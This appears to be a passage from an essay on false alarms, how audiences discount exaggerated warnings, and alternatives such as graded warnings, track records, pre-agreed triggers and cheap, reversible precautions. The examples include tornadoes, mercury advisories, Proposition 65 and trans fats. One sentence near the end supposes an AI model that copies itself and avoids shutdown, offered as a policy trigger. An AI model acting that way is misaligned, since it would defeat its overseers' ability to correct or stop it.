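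Some of these differences suggest that false alarms about technology damage trust more than false storm warnings do. A person who shelters for half an hour and then learns that the storm has passed feels relief, as most of the people in the surveys reported, but a company that abandons a product because of a false alarm has lost money and has a reason to tell everyone about the mistake. Other differences suggest that false alarms about technology do less damage. Different people warn about different technologies, so a failed prediction about famine needn't lower anyone's trust in an engineer who warns about dams.

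The more useful finding from the tornado studies is that residents misremembered how often warnings were false. They guessed that fewer than half were, when nearly nine in ten were, even though they had only a small number of warnings to keep track of, all from the same source and about the same hazard. People who say that warnings about technology "always" turn out wrong are relying on memories of a much messier record, so they are unlikely to have learned from experience how much to discount such warnings.

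### Dividing by five

Suppose listeners think people who warn about technology exaggerate fivefold, so they divide every stated probability by five. Some warners notice and multiply their estimates by five. One who believes a risk is 5% says it is 25%, and her listeners take it to be 5%. An honest forecaster who also believes the risk is 5% says so, and his listeners take it to be 1%. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the risk is above 2%, listeners will act on the exaggerated warning and ignore the honest one.

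The discount also seems to reinforce itself. Listeners who check the exaggerators' past claims will find that events called 25% likely happened 5% of the time, and will conclude that they were right to divide by five. An honest forecaster can either be ignored or exaggerate too, and if he exaggerates, the listeners' assumption becomes more accurate.

Discounting does the most harm to warnings about large risks. If listeners divide every stated probability by five, even a claim of certainty will convince them of only a 20% risk. To convince them of a 30% risk, a warner would have to claim 150%.

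Listeners could choose the discount more carefully. Suppose that half of warners are honest, half multiply the risk by five, and nobody can tell them apart, and that 1% risks are four times as common as 5% risks. Out of every five claims of "5%", four then come from exaggerators who face a 1% risk and one comes from an honest forecaster who faces a 5% risk. The average risk is 1.8%, so listeners should treat a claim of "5%" as 1.8%. That estimate is right on average, but it is much too low for the honest forecaster's risk and too high for the exaggerators'. The discount reduces the reward for exaggerating but does not eliminate it.

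*Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyzes what happens when a listener knows that an adviser has somewhat different interests and can misstate the facts without penalty. Suppose a danger is equally likely to have any level from 0 to 100, and the listener wants a precaution of the same level, while the warner always wants 10 points more. If the listener believed her exact numbers, she would add 10 to each, and if he subtracted 10 to correct for this, she would add 20.

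Exact numbers are therefore useless, but two words can still inform the listener. The warner says "low" if the danger is below 30 and "high" if it is above. The listener responds to each word with the average danger it implies, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". At a danger of exactly 30, the warner wants a precaution of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so she doesn't care which word she uses. She prefers "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted a precaution 25 points above the danger instead of 10, she would always say "high" and the listener would learn nothing.

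On this account, campaigners' warnings may lack numbers because listeners wouldn't believe them anyway. But many warners don't know the probability, so a lack of numbers doesn't prove hidden motives. The argument applies only to warnings that cost nothing to make, not to a costly act such as a carmaker's recall.

People who issue warnings can also respond to doubters by warning less often. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have adopted "a higher threshold for warning." They now raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But his 2009 study with Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the Weather Service couldn't save lives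 by accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms, or the reverse.

### When a discount corrects itself

Exaggeration is easier to control if listeners can find out who exaggerates. Suppose two forecasters each give a hundred events a 5% chance, but one is honest and the other has multiplied the true chance by five. About five of the honest forecaster's events should happen, and about one of the exaggerator's. If listeners distrust any forecaster who had at most one event happen, they will catch the exaggerator 74% of the time and wrongly distrust the honest forecaster only 4% of the time. After three hundred forecasts they would hardly ever confuse the two. They could then accept the honest forecaster's numbers and divide the exaggerator's by five, so the exaggerator would gain nothing by continuing.

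The correction depends on several conditions. The events must be frequent, or a hundred forecasts will take centuries. Listeners must survive their mistakes to learn from them. Someone must record how the forecasts turn out, since people do not do this reliably by themselves. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public when a tornado warning has proved false, or why. Listeners must also keep a separate record for each source. If they combine the two forecasters' records, they will see six events in two hundred forecasts and divide both forecasters' numbers by about 1.7, which is wrong for each.

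A single irreversible disaster meets none of these conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives human extinction a 5% chance by a certain date, and listeners think she is equally likely to be honest or to have exaggerated a 1% risk. If the date passes without extinction, the probability that she is honest should fall only from 50% to 49%. If extinction happens, that probability would rise to 83%, but nobody would be alive to use the information.

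Listeners who count warnings simply as right or wrong will do worse. Each year without a disaster looks like another mistake by the warners, so the listeners have a reason to discount warnings more, and only the disaster would show that they had gone too far. The same thing happens more slowly with harms that people survive but can't easily see, such as those from leaded petrol.

Smaller accidents can provide some of the missing feedback. If a warner predicts that a technology will cause a certain kind of accident within three years, listeners can check her prediction without waiting for a catastrophe. They should be careful about applying the result to her warnings about more distant risks, because forecasters in the 2022 tournament who were accurate about near events were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried about distant ones.

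### What it costs to believe every warning

Refusing to discount warnings is also expensive, even when each precaution is small. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year, or about $11.50 an hour. The figure overstates the loss, since people who ignore a warning go on with their day. Warnings then covered whole counties, although a tornado crosses only a small part of one, so much of the cost came from warning people who were never in the storm's path.

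People who heed a warning may also give up something good. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised women of childbearing age to avoid a few kinds of high-mercury fish, but noted that seafood was an important part of their diet. *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings* (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2019) describes a study of shoppers' purchases by Shimshack and Ward, who found that at-risk households bought less fish of every kind. These households lost healthy fatty acids along with the mercury, which left each worse off by the equivalent of about $30. If they had switched to safer fish, each would have gained about $587. The mercury warning was accurate, so discounting it would have been the wrong remedy for shoppers who needed to know which fish to buy.

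Pinker argues that people can only worry about so much, and that a long list of exotic dangers draws attention away from climate change and nuclear war. Robinson and colleagues make a similar point about a mother who gives her child a hundred warnings. Telling him not to play in puddles may protect him from a cold, but it does net harm if he then pays slightly less attention when she tells him to look before crossing the road. They call this a reasonable speculation and have no measurement of how much attention one warning takes from another. Warnings could also reinforce each other, for instance if a scare about one chemical led people to support testing others.

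Fatalism would be worse than distraction, because a fatalist believes the warning and still does nothing. Pinker's 2013 survey found a similar attitude among people who expected their way of life to end, but they may have felt hopeless already, so the survey doesn't show that warnings caused the attitude. Pinker also cites polls in which between a quarter and a third of Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime, though many of them may have got the idea from religion rather than from scientists.

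Mackie gives a more direct example, the false alert in January 2018 that told people across Hawaii a missile was on its way. Some accounts describe fatalism among those waiting for it, and some people had lingering symptoms of trauma afterwards. Warnings seem more likely to cause fatalism when they give people nothing useful to do. People have more reason to act if they are told that a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and that a particular measure would halve that chance than if they are told they are doomed.

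### Alternatives to a uniform discount

Robinson and colleagues criticise warning systems that use the same words for large and small dangers. Under Proposition 65, a law that California voters passed in 1986, businesses must warn customers about more than 800 chemicals. A product may need a label if it gives someone exposed to it for 70 years more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of cancer. Smoking is more than 10,000 times as dangerous as that. But when researchers in Illinois showed consumers the label's wording, 35% thought that a product carrying it was at least as dangerous as a pack of cigarettes. Other shoppers may see the label so often that they stop reading it, and so miss the few products that pose a serious risk.

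A graded warning would distinguish large risks from small ones, ideally by giving a probability. In the road-salting experiment, LeClerc gave some students the chance of freezing along with the advice. When the program advised salting at the correct threshold of 20%, adding this probability reduced the expected loss per night from $1,050 to $991, a saving of about $3,500 over the 60 nights. The students also followed the advice more closely. Raising the threshold to 30% to avoid false alarms produced no significant improvement.

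Robinson and colleagues doubt that most people can use such numbers when they shop. The experiment doesn't settle this, because its students made the same decision 60 times, which is easier than shopping for many different products. Shoppers may do better with simple categories, like those in the chart that American agencies issued in 2017 to show which fish are safe and how often to eat them. Governments, however, can hire people to interpret the numbers when choosing between expensive precautions.

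The students' probabilities came from real weather forecasts with a good track record. A campaigner's "10%" has no such record, and listeners might not believe it, for the reason Crawford and Sobel give. Probabilities therefore need to come with a separate record for each source, including sources that offer reassurance. A record can discourage exaggeration by a warner who expects to make many more forecasts, because she has something to lose, but it can't restrain someone who plans to warn only once.

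Grades are also informative only if warners use the whole scale. Robinson and colleagues note that the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to catastrophe, has stood within ten minutes of midnight since 1998. The danger may have been high throughout, but listeners who have never seen the clock show a moderate risk can't learn much from a severe reading.

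Two sides that can't agree on a probability may still agree in advance on what would justify action. In 1976 American officials could have stored the swine flu vaccine and announced that they would begin injections if the virus appeared outside Fort Dix. Critics would have known what evidence would prove them wrong, and officials would have had a reason to hold off when none appeared. A government could likewise decide now what it would do if testers found that an AI model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project took that sign seriously.

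A badly chosen condition can be worse than none. Emery Hayhurst argued that leaded petrol would already have poisoned people if it were dangerous, but he overlooked harm that builds up slowly. A useful condition must be something the danger would cause early enough for people to act. With the flu, officials feared that waiting would leave too little time. If a technology might do irreversible harm without any earlier sign, no such condition exists, and the sides must return to arguing about probabilities.

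Cheap precautions avoid much of that argument. If a measure is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, listeners who divide every forecast by five will still adopt it when an honest forecaster says 5%, so he has no need to exaggerate. In 2003 the FDA required food companies to list trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, on their labels. It estimated the cost at $139–275 million, not counting any lasting effect on prices or taste, and the health benefits over twenty years at $13–27 billion. Even if it had overestimated the benefits fortyfold, they would still have exceeded the estimated cost. Consumption of trans fats fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012 as many companies changed their recipes, though lawsuits and local bans probably contributed too.

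Reversible precautions limit the damage from a false alarm, provided that someone does reverse them. Robinson and colleagues observe that legislatures and agencies don't like to give up their right to warn. Roasting coffee beans produces a chemical that California lists as a carcinogen, so cafés had to post cancer warnings. The state didn't propose exempting coffee until 2018, 32 years after voters passed the law requiring such warnings. A precaution with an end date would expire unless its supporters could show that it was still needed. People who warn of a danger might also find it easier to win support for a two-year restriction than for a permanent one, without exaggerating the danger.
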